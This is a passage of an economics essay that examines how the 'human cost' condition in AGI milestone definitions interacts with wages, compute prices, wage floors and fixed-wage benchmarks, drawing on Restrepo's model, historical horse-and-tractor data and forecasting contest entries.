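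The result concerns total wages, so workers with a particular skill can still lose. It also compares AGI with an economy that has no compute. Thompson and colleagues are much less certain that workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation, and the proof doesn't rule out a loss from that move.

The proof fails if production needs other scarce resources, such as land, because the zone would have to compete for them with the AGI economy. Restrepo acknowledges this, but answers that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. That total could rise even if wages fell, which would leave workers who own no land worse off. Benzell and Fradkin give the example of people who retreat to the forest and find that the AI has already used the wood. They add that investors might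 stop paying for the tools and training that make people productive, because AI offers a better return.

### What the model implies for the human-cost clause

Restrepo does not discuss forecasting milestones, but his formulas determine when the human-cost clause holds. A machine's cost in any task is *A* times that task's *α*. A worker's wage is *A* times the largest *α* among her tasks, or less if she does supplementary work that machines don't do.

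| Kind of task | Machine cost | Strict clause | Weak clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker's less compute-heavy tasks | below her wage | met | met |
| Her most compute-heavy task | equal to her wage | not met | met |
| Supplementary work left to people | above her wage | not met | not met |

In the last row of the earlier table, a machine doing desk work costs $9.49 an hour and a person costs $94.87, so machines are strictly cheaper. In care work, the two cost the same. For the supplementary case, suppose the economy also has musicians who can do no other work. Replacing one takes 50 units of compute, or about $474 an hour, but there are so many musicians that an extra hour of music is worth only $40. The musicians therefore earn $40 an hour, nobody uses machines to play music, and both clauses fail.

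If all work is a bottleneck, the strict clause never becomes true, while the weak clause eventually becomes true and stays true. If people keep any supplementary work, both clauses are false under a definition that covers every task. The contest's "nearly all" could still be satisfied if a few musicians kept their work, but perhaps not if Restrepo is right in his conjecture that much of today's work is supplementary and that machines may never take it over.

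A capability milestone does entail the weak clause, then, when combined with some further premises:

- Compute grows until it is worth using in every bottleneck task.
- Compute does at least some of each kind of work, as it must if all work is a bottleneck.
- No other scarce input stops the economy from growing.
- Markets are competitive, and the price of compute includes any robots and energy that the work requires.

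With these premises, employers use machines in every task, and they wouldn't do so if people were cheaper.

In the example, the weak clause first holds when there is enough compute to do all the work that people are doing, but the model doesn't predict when that will be. If Restrepo's figures for the brain are a fair guide to the compute required, matching eight billion people would take between 8,000 and 8 million times today's compute, or 13 to 23 doublings. Machines may well need much less compute than a brain to do the same job, which would bring the date forward. Even so, a forecaster could expect AGI in Restrepo's sense by 2035 and reasonably doubt that the weak clause will hold by 2043.

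The strict clause can hold even while people have jobs, if they all do work that the surveys exclude because it requires a human. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Alex Imas called such work the relational sector. He gave the example of a doctor who delivers a diagnosis and offers support after machines have done the rest of the job. If relational work paid everyone $200 an hour and a care machine cost $94.87, machines would be strictly cheaper in every task that counts. But there would have to be enough relational work for everybody, because people who couldn't get it would still earn the value of the compute they replace in some task that counts.

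### Gradual and sudden transitions

In Restrepo's model, pay adjusts instantly. If pay instead lagged by a year, the strict clause might be true for a time, as it was in the earlier example, depending on what limits automation.

In a compute-binding transition, engineers know how to automate a task before there is enough compute to make automating it worthwhile. Machines first take over the worker's task that needs the least compute, and her pay declines gradually while she moves to other work. Her pay then rises until machines start doing her next task, and it eventually settles at the cost of replacing her in the task that needs the most compute.

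A delay in adjusting pay does not make the strict clause hold here. In the last task that machines enter, people were cheaper until that moment, and their pay had been rising toward the machine's cost. If employers are late to raise pay, people stay cheaper for longer. By the time pay catches up, the price of compute has stopped falling, so machines do not become cheaper than people. This assumes that *α* stays fixed once a machine exists. If engineers keep reducing it, pay can fall more slowly than the machine's cost, and the strict clause can hold for a while.

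In an algorithm-binding transition, compute is plentiful and firms automate each task as soon as someone works out how. Suppose, in the example, that nobody can build a care machine until there are 40 units of compute per hour of human labour. By then people earn $189.74 an hour in care, and compute costs $4.74 a unit, so the new machine could do an hour's work for $47.43. Firms quickly adopt it, the price of compute doubles to $9.49, and pay halves to $94.87, the point at which a person and a machine cost the same. The halving is consistent with the no-AGI proof, because pay is still above the original $30.

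If the price of compute adjusts immediately but pay takes a year to adjust, care costs $94.87 by machine and $189.74 by human workers during that year, so the strict clause is true throughout. If the milestone requires only feasibility, the clause is true even sooner, before firms have bid up the price of compute.

That works in an economy with one skill. With many skills, workers probably lose their last protected task at different times. For example, nurses' pay may already have fallen to the cost of the machines that can replace them by the time engineers automate the hardest part of plumbing. For a year, while plumbers' pay adjusts, machines are cheaper than plumbers at everything, but they cost the same as nurses. The strict clause is true of the whole economy only if the last task in every skill is automated before pay in any skill has finished adjusting. This could happen if one very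 general system mastered all the remaining tasks at once.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, thinks the algorithm-binding case looks more like the present, since AI's abilities have been advancing in leaps. He compares the wage premiums in Restrepo's model to the pay of American construction workers on data-centre projects, who earn about 32% more than workers on other sites. The comparison is suggestive at best, because a building boom would raise their pay without any automation. Restrepo expects that the real path could mix the two cases. He adds in his slides that demand from a few very valuable uses, such as science, could keep compute out of the rest of the economy. In his model, giving science priority in the short run is efficient, and would make the transition more gradual and delay the point at which the weak clause is met.

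### Physical work that takes far more compute

In a September 2025 note, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara asks what happens if physical work is much harder to automate than cognitive work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, often take far more compute than tasks they find hard, such as mathematics. Bara assumes that physical work requires ten million times as much compute as cognitive work, and that some physical bottlenecks require an infinite amount.

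Bara presents this as dropping an assumption that all work is equally costly to automate, but Restrepo doesn't make that assumption. His wage formula depends on *α* differing between tasks. A finite gap, however large, therefore changes when his long-run results occur but not the results themselves. In Bara's numerical example, compute grows by about 22% a year, and machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and start doing physical work after 92 years.

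Those dates depend on inputs he calls rough. The example uses the whole world's computing capacity but a labour supply equal to only about half a million full-time workers. A workforce of 3.5 billion would push both dates back by about 44 years. Faster growth in compute would bring them forward. If compute doubled every year, physical automation would start after 27 years instead of 92. Bara also reports that labour's share of income falls to zero by year 100, but Restrepo's formula gives about 17% that year and 1% around year 115.

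The long-run results change if *α* is infinite for an essential physical task, meaning that machines cannot do it at all. People then keep that task, their pay rises as the rest of the economy grows, and in Bara's version labour keeps a constant share of income. But the capability milestone has not been reached in that case, so the example is not evidence about whether capability entails the weak clause.

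Bara's other possibility, that the supply of compute stops growing, matters more. Suppose the supply in the desk-and-care table stops at 4 units per hour of human labour. Machines can do both jobs, so the capability milestone has been met, but a care machine always costs $150 an hour and a person $60, so the weak clause is permanently false. Restrepo treats the growth of compute as given, but Thompson and colleagues argue that if the cost of doing tasks with AI falls slowly, investors may find it unprofitable to build the compute that full automation would need, and its supply could level off.

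### What a person adds to a firm

In Restrepo's model, a worker's value is the sum of the values of the tasks she does. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) includes this kind of economy as a special case, but also lets firms value coordination, which is whatever helps a group work together, such as understanding its norms or passing on information accurately.

Without coordination, they find, firms employ nobody when

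(human ÷ machine productivity in the person's best task) ≤ (the least she will work for ÷ the rent of a machine).

In one of their examples, machines are twice as productive as people at every task. If a machine rents for $100 an hour, an hour of a person's work can replace at most $50 of machine time. If people won't work for less than $60 an hour, no firm will hire them.

Coordination adds a term to the left-hand side. The term is positive if people coordinate better than machines, and its magnitude increases with firm size. With this term, firms in the same example hire people for $60 or more if people's advantage in coordination is large enough, even though a machine can still do an hour's worth of any of their tasks for $50. Machines can therefore be strictly cheaper in every task while people keep their jobs for what they add to everyone else's work, which undercuts the claim that every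 employed person is a counterexample to the strict clause. The claim would still hold if coordination counted as a task, but the survey wording does not settle whether it does.

People seem to have this advantage now. Imas and colleagues cite estimates implying that doubling a team of AI agents raises its output by only about 40–60%, although these ignore the value of finishing sooner. If machines become the better coordinators, the extra term turns negative. Patel argued in his interview that future production will be organised around machines that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow, so even a worker with a comparative advantage would be hard to fit in. Phil Trammell, an economist who was also a guest, agreed that one person could reduce the speed or quality of the whole product. If a worker replaced $95 worth of compute an hour but caused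 $100 worth of delays and errors, a firm would turn her away even if she offered to work for nothing.

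## Limits on how cheap people and machines can get

Most people would refuse further pay cuts long before their pay reached zero. If pay stops falling at some point and the cost of machines does not, machines eventually become cheaper than people in every task, and the strict clause is met.

The economist Wassily Leontief made the same argument about earlier kinds of automation. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he granted that a drastic general wage cut would "temporarily arrest" the adoption of labour-saving machines, but he expected the old trend to return. His reason, given in a 1983 chapter reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015), was that tractors and other machines can improve without limit, whereas cuts to feed rations or wages "have definite limits". The argument depends on both claims, because if machines also stop getting cheaper, people may be able to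 match them for ever.

### Three kinds of floor

People who say that wages have a floor can mean quite different things, and the milestone's fate depends on which they mean.

The price of compute may set a floor under pay, as it does at $94.87 an hour in the version of the desk-and-care example based on Restrepo's model. People might be willing to work for much less, but machines cannot undercut this floor because it equals their own cost, so only the weak clause is satisfied.

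The human cost floor is the least an employer can spend in total to hire someone. Machines can cost less than this, and once they do, people cannot match that cost even if they would accept lower pay. If that happens in every task, the strict clause is true.

The machine cost floor for a task is the lowest cost at which machines can do it, given the energy, hardware and materials they need. If this floor is no lower than the human cost floor for even one task, people can keep matching machines on cost in that task, and the strict clause may never be met.

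The earlier version of the example, in which the price of compute halves every year, shows how the last two interact. Suppose no employer can hire anyone for less than $5 an hour. In year 6 the care machine costs $7.81, and people match it. In year 7 it costs $3.91, which people cannot match, so the strict clause is met. Nobody has a job by then, so the machine's cost is being compared with the $5 at which somebody would work, not with a wage that anybody earns.

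Now suppose compute never falls below $1 a unit. An hour of care takes 10 units, so the care machine never costs less than $10 an hour. People can keep working for $10, which is well above their floor, so the strict clause never holds. The table gives the first year in which the strict clause holds for each of several human cost floors.

| Human cost floor, per hour | If compute keeps halving in price | If compute never falls below $1 |
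|---|---|---|
| $20 | year 5 | year 5 |
| $15 | year 6 | year 6 |
| $5 | year 7 | never |
| $1 | year 9 | never |
| none | never | never |

### Horses and tractors

Leontief wrote in 1983 that lower wages could delay a worker's replacement by a machine, just as smaller oat rations could delay a horse's replacement by a tractor. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark (2006) observed in *A Farewell to Alms* that there was always a wage at which all the horses could have kept working, but it was "so low that it did not pay their feed", let alone the cost of breeding replacements.

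Clark also explains why economists have disagreed about whether machines can cause lasting unemployment. When Ricardo argued in 1821 that they could, he assumed that workers received a fixed subsistence wage. Later economists realised that an extra worker always adds something if employers can vary their mix of machines and people, so there is some wage at which everybody could have a job. Ricardo's fixed wage is a human cost floor, and without it wages can fall until people find work. Clark points out that this reasoning doesn't guarantee how high those wages will be.

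On American farms, prices adjusted for decades before the floor took effect. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, studied the spread of the tractor between 1910 and 1960. Tractor prices fell steeply in the 1910s and early 1920s, and horse prices fell nearly as much. After inflation, a mature horse in 1925 was worth less than half as much as in 1915. Tractors also increased farm output, which lowered crop prices and made horses cheaper to feed. The spread of tractors on the Great Plains helped horses compete with them in the South, because both regions bought horses and feed in national markets.

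Many studies had found little difference in cost between farming with horses and farming with tractors. Olmstead and Rhode argue that this similarity was temporary. A farmer will keep a horse as long as its work pays for its upkeep, but a breeder will raise a colt only if a grown horse sells for more than it costs to rear. They found that a permanent 10% fall in the ratio of horse prices to rearing costs reduced the number of colts per horse by about 7–9%. The number of work animals on farms peaked at 20.7 million in 1923, and fewer than 3 million remained by 1960.

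Prices explain only part of why farms used horses and tractors together for so long. Early tractors could plough a field but could not cultivate growing crops, so many farms needed both, and most could not do without horses until the early 1940s. People also differ from horses in that parents do not have children to sell their labour at a profit, so a fall in wages would not shrink the workforce as quickly as a fall in horse prices shrank the herd. People and machines could therefore remain tied on cost for longer than horses and tractors did.

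*Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on what the horse's decline implies for workers, shows why comparative advantage did not save horses. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of goods, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. The acre it ploughs each day frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if hauling those 10 ton-miles earns less than the horse's daily upkeep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

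*Jobs threatened by machines* (2016), a New York Times column, reported that most economists had not accepted Leontief's comparison of workers to horses, but that this consensus was starting to weaken. Leontief himself wrote that human beings are not horses, because they can reason and vote. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee added that people own capital and can revolt. They gave the example of Alaska, where residents voted two to one for a constitutional amendment that set up a fund from oil revenues. The fund paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014.

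People with assets can refuse badly paid work, and voters can outlaw it. These are good reasons to expect people to fare better than horses did, but they don't show that the milestone will remain unmet. Such refusals or bans would raise the minimum cost of human labor, making the strict clause easier to satisfy.

### What keeps people from getting cheaper

The most basic limit on how cheap human labor can get is subsistence. Someone who needs $40 a day for food and shelter must earn $5 an hour if she works eight hours a day, or about $3.33 if she works twelve.

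Other income lowers the wage she needs to subsist. Alaska's 2014 dividend, about $5 a day, would reduce what she has to earn in eight hours of work to about $4.35 an hour. A dividend of $40 a day would remove the subsistence floor. The lowest wage she would accept, which economists call her reservation wage, would then depend on how much she valued her free time. If she wanted at least $12 an hour to give it up, her floor would rise from $5 to $12, and the strict clause would come true in year 6 instead of year 7. If she enjoyed the work enough to do it for $1 an hour, the clause would not come true until year 9.

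The strict clause stays false if people can match the machines' cost in even one task, so it depends most on those who would work for the least. A rise in average wealth may not affect them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorest half of the population generally owns little more than 5% of all wealth. Dividends from AI companies would do little to raise the reservation wage of someone who owns no shares.

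A minimum wage limits how far pay can fall for everyone the law covers. In the example, the strict clause becomes true earlier, in year 6 with a minimum of $15 an hour and in year 5 with a minimum of $20. But laws differ between countries and often do not cover the self-employed. If the definition means human workers anywhere, a bookkeeper who works online from a country without a minimum wage could keep the clause false.

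Employing a person costs money even if she works for nothing, because her employer has to recruit, train and supervise her and correct her mistakes. If one hour of her work in twenty contains an error that costs $60 to find and fix, those errors add an average of $3 to the cost of each hour. The cost of correcting machines' errors likewise belongs in machine cost. Leontief thought that in many operations even "dirt-cheap labor" could not compete with very powerful or sophisticated machines. He described a new copper smelter that had cost $450 million to build and needed fewer than fifty workers per shift. At a capital cost of 10% a year, the smelter costs about $5,100 an hour whether or not it is running well. A worker who slowed it down by 1% would add about $51 to the cost of every hour she worked.

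Overheads are probably the most dependable source of a human cost floor, because neither a dividend nor enthusiasm for the job removes them. But they vary widely between tasks, and may be very small where a person works alone with simple tools.

Governments can move several of these floors. They set minimum wages, affect reservation wages through benefits, and raise overheads through payroll taxes and compulsory insurance. Leontief's proposals would move the milestone in different directions. He wanted people to share the remaining work by working fewer hours, but warned that raising hourly pay to make up for the lost hours would make employers adopt labour-saving machines sooner. He preferred to let market wages reflect competition from machines and supplement people's incomes from outside the market.

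A wage subsidy would work similarly. If people need $5 an hour and the state pays $3 of it, employers can hire them for $2. The strict clause is then not met until year 8, when the care machine costs $1.95. The machines are the same with or without the subsidy, so two forecasters who agree about AI could disagree about the milestone's date because they expect different legislation.

### Energy and subsistence

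In an economy where only people work, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long. Workers would starve, labour would become scarce, and pay would recover. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that pay would no longer recover this way once AI could replace people in all work, because machines would take the missing workers' places. The lowest possible cost of labour would then be the cost of running a machine, and Barnett thinks a machine's energy needs could be far lower than a person's. People get tired, lose concentration and forget things, so an AI without these weaknesses would do more work per unit of energy even if its hardware were no more efficient than a human body.

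Clark puts the food intake of the average American man at about 2,700 kilocalories a day, which averages 130 watts over the whole day, or about 390 watts if divided among eight working hours. A machine that did his job on less than 390 watts would use less energy than his food contains. Even a machine that used several times that much could cost less to run than his food, because energy from the grid usually costs much less than the same amount of energy in food.

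Barnett adds that people and machines may compete for land. If an acre earns more hosting computers than growing food, its owner will prefer computers. Food then becomes more expensive, which raises the cost of keeping a person alive while wages are falling.

He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. He calls these guesses, and they depend on his view that fixed resources such as land will eventually limit growth.

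These are not the odds of reaching the milestone. Suppose wages fall to $3 an hour and people who also receive dividends keep working at that rate. Pay is then below subsistence, but if the machine also costs $3 an hour, the strict clause is false because the machine is not cheaper. Conversely, a minimum wage can make the strict clause true even if no employer has offered a wage below subsistence.

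Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare, because people could live on investments, government support or charity. Such income weakens subsistence as a floor on wages, since someone with enough of it doesn't need her wage to pay for food. So machines that use less energy than people might not be cheaper than people who live on dividends. Barnett also acknowledges that regulation could protect human workers, that customers may prefer them, and that people may be slow to trust AI with management. Customers' preferences matter less to the survey milestone, which excludes work that requires a human.

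A machine's energy needs set the least it could cost, but its actual cost depends on what else its chips could do. In Restrepo's model, the care machine would cost $94.87 an hour even if it used only a few cents' worth of electricity, because other customers would pay that much for the compute. Energy would set the cost of labour only if compute became so plentiful that its most valuable remaining uses were worth little more than the cost of running it.

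### Making people cheaper to sustain

Technology could also lower the human cost floor. Machines that can do every job can grow food, build houses and provide medical care, so people may be able to live on much less. Suppose the floor in the example starts at $5 in year 0 and falls by 20% a year. The care machine's cost then drops below it in year 10 instead of year 7. If the floor halved every year, as the price of compute does, the machine's cost would never drop below it.

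The essay on horse employment notes that the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, yet the number of draft animals declined steadily after 1925. One explanation in the discussion below the essay is that tractors did not reduce the cost of shelter, veterinary care or the farmer's time. For people, the equivalent would be overhead costs that stay high while food gets cheaper.

According to another contribution to the same discussion, most workers need equipment, but investors can put their money into fully automated production instead. In a simple model with standard assumptions, wages stay level only if the technology that helps people work improves at least a third as fast as the technology that replaces them. If the first improves by 2% a year and the second by 10%, wages fall by about 2% a year. People could still live on their pay if the cost of living fell faster than wages.

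A human body will always need some food and space, so cheaper living seems more likely to delay than to prevent machines becoming cheaper than human workers. More radical technology might shrink people's bodies or copy their minds onto computers, but it is doubtful whether the results would count as the "human workers" in the definition.

### What keeps machines from getting cheaper

Leontief's claim that machines can improve without limit is hard to accept as a claim about cost. A care robot needs metal and motors, however little its compute costs. If it costs $30,000 and works 20,000 hours before it wears out, the robot alone adds $1.50 to the cost of each hour of care. That would not matter if the human cost floor were $5 an hour, but it would keep the strict clause from being met if someone were willing and able to do the job for $1 an hour. The machine cost floor is likely to be much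 lower in desk work, where a machine needs little besides compute and electricity.

Human supervision could also keep machine costs up. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still have to direct and verify the work of AI agents, and that leaving it unverified would cause hidden damage. Suppose each hour of machine care needs fifteen minutes of checking by a person who costs $5 an hour. In year 7 the machine's care then costs $3.91 plus $1.25, or $5.16, which is more than the $5 a person would charge to provide it. In year 8 the total falls to $3.20. Checking delays the milestone by a year but cannot prevent it, because fifteen minutes of a person's time costs less than a full hour.

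The cost of having people check the machines' work is relevant to a definition that allows human help. The surveys require "unaided" machines, and checking is itself a task. If people still have to do it, the machines have not reached the capability milestone, so their cost is not yet in question.

### The premise that connects capability to cost

For a capability milestone to entail the strict clause whatever happens to wages, it needs this bridging premise:

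*In every task, machine cost falls below the human cost floor.*

If the premise holds, nobody can work as cheaply as a machine in any task, so the strict clause, that machines are cheaper than human workers in every task, is true. If the premise is false, people could match the machine's cost in at least one task, and they will if pay is flexible enough. The clause could still be true for a while if pay falls slowly, but the machines' abilities alone would not guarantee it.

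The premise must hold in all tasks at the same time, and the prices compared must be for the same amount of work. If the fastest carer does two hours' worth of ordinary work in an hour and would accept $5 for that hour, the machine must do one hour's worth of ordinary work for less than $2.50.

*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) models the delay between a machine's ability to replace labour and its ability to do so at a competitive cost. In the model, the cost of replacing a unit of labour falls as AI becomes more capable, and the delay ends when that cost equals the wage. The calculation gives a date if the wage is known, but if the wage falls along with the machine's cost, it gives no date when machines become strictly cheaper. Using the human cost floor instead of the wage solves this problem. In the running example, the care machine costs 500/2ᵗ dollars an hour after *t*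 years, so it is cheaper than a floor of *F* dollars when

*t* > log₂(500/*F*).

With a wage floor of $5, the milestone is reached after about 6.6 years, so year 7 is the first year in the table to qualify. Each time the floor halves, the milestone comes one year later, and without a floor it is never reached.

To get from a capability forecast to the strict clause, a forecaster has to estimate how likely the bridging premise is to hold once machines have the abilities. She therefore needs to know what machines will cost in the task where they are most expensive, and the least an employer could pay a person to do it. If that task is physical, she can learn little about either amount from falling costs in desk work.

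## Comparing machines with a fixed wage

The human cost floor provides a threshold for a machine's cost, but it is hard to estimate and changes with dividends, laws and subsidies. A simpler remedy is to compare the machine's cost with a fixed wage. On the fixed-wage reading, a care machine has to cost less than, say, $30 an hour in year-0 dollars, whatever carers earn by the time it exists. One well-known forecasting contest began with a definition of this kind.

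### Twenty-five dollars an hour

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that changed its staff's minds about AI. One question was whether AGI would arrive by 1 January 2043. The staff illustrated AGI by describing a world in which, for any person who can do any job, some computer program "can do the same job for $25/hr or less".

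The cost limit for such a program would stay the same even if wages doubled or collapsed by 2043. But the $25 figure served more as a benchmark than a requirement. The fund would count AGI as developed once AI systems caused a transformation as profound as the one such a world would bring. Machines that left some jobs to people could qualify, and so could machines that drove humanity extinct without any surge in economic growth. Nick Beckstead, who then worked at the fund, supplied its probabilities for AGI, which were 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100.

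FTX filed for bankruptcy before the contest closed, and the fund's team resigned. In a note added to the Future Fund announcement, Beckstead urged entrants to submit their work to a contest that Open Philanthropy was planning. Open Philanthropy (2023) called this the "spiritual successor" to the first contest and kept the 2043 date. But the definition Schukraft and Favaloro published for it used "roughly human cost or less" instead of the earlier $25. Read literally, this makes the definition depend on the market wage again.

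In their entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) restored the number by defining "roughly human cost or less" as less than $25 an hour, including compute, any robot body and a share of the cost of training. They chose a figure above what 90% of workers earned because they didn't want their case to rest on a technicality about cost. They also expected twenty years of economic growth to make $25 in 2023 money a much more common wage.

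They considered only that pay might rise. They expected AGI to threaten people's jobs, and thought the prospect of mass unemployment might lead governments to regulate it or rival powers to lash out. But they never discussed whether competition from machines might push down the pay of people who kept working, as Barnett did in 2025. Lower pay would hardly have affected their forecast, because they compared machines with a fixed wage of $25.

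### How much the choice of wage mattered

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divided the development of AGI by 2043 into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. They gave a 16% probability to the step that required the compute for an hour of human-level work to cost less than $25. Multiplying all ten probabilities gave 0.4%. If they had given the cost step 100%, the result would still have been only 2.5%, so the cost condition was not the main reason for the low figure.

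To estimate the cost step, they put the human brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, a hundred to a million times the figures Restrepo assumes. Matching that on the H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, so the cost had to fall by at least five orders of magnitude. They thought a dollar would probably buy ten to a hundred times as much computing by 2043. The rest of the reduction would have to come from machines that need far less computing than a brain. They were so unsure how much computing the machines would need that they spread their probability evenly over ten levels, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to a hundred thousand brains or more.

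The forecast is now history, and its prices are out of date, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on the wage that somebody writes down. Costs in their table rise in steps of ten, so the compute for an hour of work comes to about 25 cents, $2.50, $25, $250 and so on. The 16% is the total for all the combinations at about $2.50 or less. Another 10% lies at about $25, where compute alone would use up the whole budget and leave nothing for the robot or the training. Adding up the same table for other wages gives these results:

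| Fixed wage, per hour | Probability of the cost step | Probability of AGI by 2043 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 6% | 0.1% |
| $25 | 16% | 0.4% |
| $45 | 26% | 0.6% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a machine would have to cost $1 to undercut the world's median worker. Raising the wage from $1 to $45 makes the cost step only about four times as probable, because their uncertainty about compute requirements spans ten orders of magnitude. The exact wage therefore matters little to forecasters this unsure about machines, though it would matter far more to someone who could predict machine cost to within a factor of two.

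### What "feasibility, not adoption" implies

The surveys of AI researchers don't specify a wage, but their instruction to think of "feasibility, not adoption" suggests comparing a machine with wages it has not yet affected. In another part of the survey, which covered 39 specific tasks, Grace and colleagues defined a task as "feasible" when one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. For occupations, they explained that machines "could be built" to do the work more cheaply. Both definitions allow the comparison to be made before the machine exists.

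The instruction therefore supports a wage that lags slightly behind the machines, not a fixed one. By 2047 employers will have adopted the machines of 2046, and pay will reflect that. Suppose the care machine's cost halves smoothly over each year instead of dropping once a year, so that it falls about 6% a month. If pay takes a month to catch up, the newest feasible machine is only about 6% cheaper than a person. The strict clause is then true, but by so small a margin that few respondents can have had such a case in mind. Against a fixed $30 wage, the same machine is 87% cheaper by year 7.

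A machine that nobody has adopted also has no obvious cost per hour. At the top of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' range, training an affordable AGI would cost $700 billion. That adds $10 to each hour of work if the system does 70 billion hours, and $100 if it does 7 billion. A respondent therefore has to assume wide use to get a low cost, and it seems inconsistent to assume it for the machine's cost but not for people's wages. Holding wages fixed is still a workable convention, and businesses do the same when they estimate what a product would cost at scale while holding all other prices fixed. But the survey's wording doesn't include an instruction to adopt it.

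Readers have interpreted such definitions differently. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines advanced AI by what it can do and treats being cheaper than people as a condition for its spread. A respondent who shares this view would find the survey's instruction odd, because it tells them to ignore adoption and then asks about the cost on which adoption depends. They might ignore cost and answer only about ability. The contest's wording has no such instruction, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took it to require that machines be in use at scale by 2043. Some of the survey's respondents may also have assumed adoption, as Grace and colleagues suspected.

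It is unclear from the results which wage respondents had in mind. Grace and colleagues already give different wordings of the same question to random halves of their sample, so a future survey could test whether the choice of wage affects the answers. One half would receive the usual wording and the other a stated wage, such as $30 an hour in 2026 dollars, and the dates they gave could then be compared. Until then, the instruction is decent evidence for comparing machines with wages just before adoption, but weak evidence for using a wage fixed at the time of the survey.

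### What a fixed wage repairs

In the example where the price of compute halves every year, the strict clause never comes true against the market wage, because the wage falls along with the machine's cost. Against a fixed wage of $30, it comes true in year 5 and stays true, because each later fall in the machine's cost widens the gap. A fixed wage also means that two forecasters who expect the same machines but different minimum wages or subsidies will give the same date.

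Capability still does not entail the milestone, because a system that can do every task might cost $1,000 an hour. To get from one to the other, a forecaster needs this premise:

*In every task, machine cost falls below the fixed wage.*

This condition resembles the previous section's premise about the human cost floor but is usually easier to satisfy. In the example, machine cost falls below $30 after about 4.1 years and below a floor of $5 after about 6.6 years. The condition is also easier to judge, because the forecaster only has to predict what machines will cost, not how little people would work for.

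The drawback is that a fixed wage can differ widely from the pay of the workers whom machines are supposed to replace. AI Impacts valued the human-cost clause because AI has to be about as cheap as those workers before it changes the economy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put about 90% of workers below $25 an hour, and they conceded that an AGI without a body at that price might have little effect. A robot that cost $20 an hour would pass their test while costing more than most of the world's workers. Yet they list robots "too expensive to substitute for most low-wage human labor" among the achievements that would *not* count, so their wage threshold admits machines that they apparently meant to exclude.

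When pay rises, a fixed wage can instead be too strict a test. If pay grows by 2% a year, a worker who earned $30 an hour in 2023 would earn about $190 by 2116, the survey's even-odds date for the full automation of labour. A machine that cost $60 an hour would then be less than a third of the price of a person, but would still fail a test fixed at $30. In the version of the desk-and-care example based on Restrepo's model, the care machine never passes, because AI labour is so valuable in that economy that the machine never costs less than $94.87 an hour.

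### Rental price and production cost

The rental price of a chip is what a customer pays to use it for an hour. Its production cost is the cost of making, housing and powering it, divided by the hours it lasts. If chipmakers can expand output quickly, competition pulls the rental price down towards production cost. Otherwise, owners can charge whatever the highest bidders will pay.

According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, the cheapest cloud company rented out an H100 for $4.76 an hour in May 2023, while the chip and its electricity cost at least $1 an hour to provide. Suppose a machine needed ten such chips to do a person's job. It would cost about $10 an hour to provide, which is below a $25 threshold, but $47.60 an hour to rent, which is above it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed $2.50 per chip-hour and set aside the "market distortions" that large-scale orders would cause.

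Those distortions could be large, because demand for AI labour is also demand for chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that AGIs doing a tenth of the world's work in the late 2030s would need between 300,000 and 30 million wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips), even if chips had become a hundred times better. The world made about 2 million of the most advanced wafers in 2022, and a new factory takes three to five years to build. They treated a possible shortage as a separate step, with a 46% chance that there would be enough chips and power. But in a market, a chip shortage would raise rental prices, so many of the futures that fail at that step would already have failed a cost test based on rental prices. Separating the two steps therefore makes most sense if the $25 refers to production cost.

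In the running example, suppose the production cost of compute keeps halving, but from year 4 high demand keeps the rental price at $4 or more per unit. An hour of care takes ten units.

| Year | Care machine, production cost | Care machine, rental price | Below $30 at production cost | Below $30 at rental price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $62.50 | $62.50 | no | no |
| 4 | $31.25 | $40.00 | no | no |
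| 5 | $15.63 | $40.00 | yes | no |
| 6 | $7.81 | $40.00 | yes | no |
| 7 | $3.91 | $40.00 | yes | no |

The machines are identical in the last two columns. The clause stays false on the rental measure as long as demand holds the price at $4, and that may last longer the more useful AI labour is.

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell defined full automation as a state in which machines can make everything people consume, using inputs "that currently cost less than what humans currently earn" for the labour in the same product. The two uses of "currently" fix input prices and wages at their present levels, so the condition is unaffected if wages later fall or demand drives up the price of chips. Trammell needed a definition that did not depend on future wages because he was asking how full automation would affect them, a question he thinks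 theory alone cannot settle.

Trammell also explained why input prices might rise. If a robot can do a person's work with a kilowatt-hour of electricity, that kilowatt-hour is worth a lot, and power plant owners will be able to charge a lot for it, unless crowding lowers everyone's productivity. This was his answer to people who ask why anyone would hire them at a decent wage if a robot could do the same work so cheaply. Suppose a kilowatt-hour costs 10 cents today and a robot can use it to provide an hour of care. If demand for electricity to run robots raised the price to $40, the robot would no longer be cheaper than a worker at a fixed wage of $30. The robot would still meet Trammell's definition, because its electricity costs 10 cents at today's prices.

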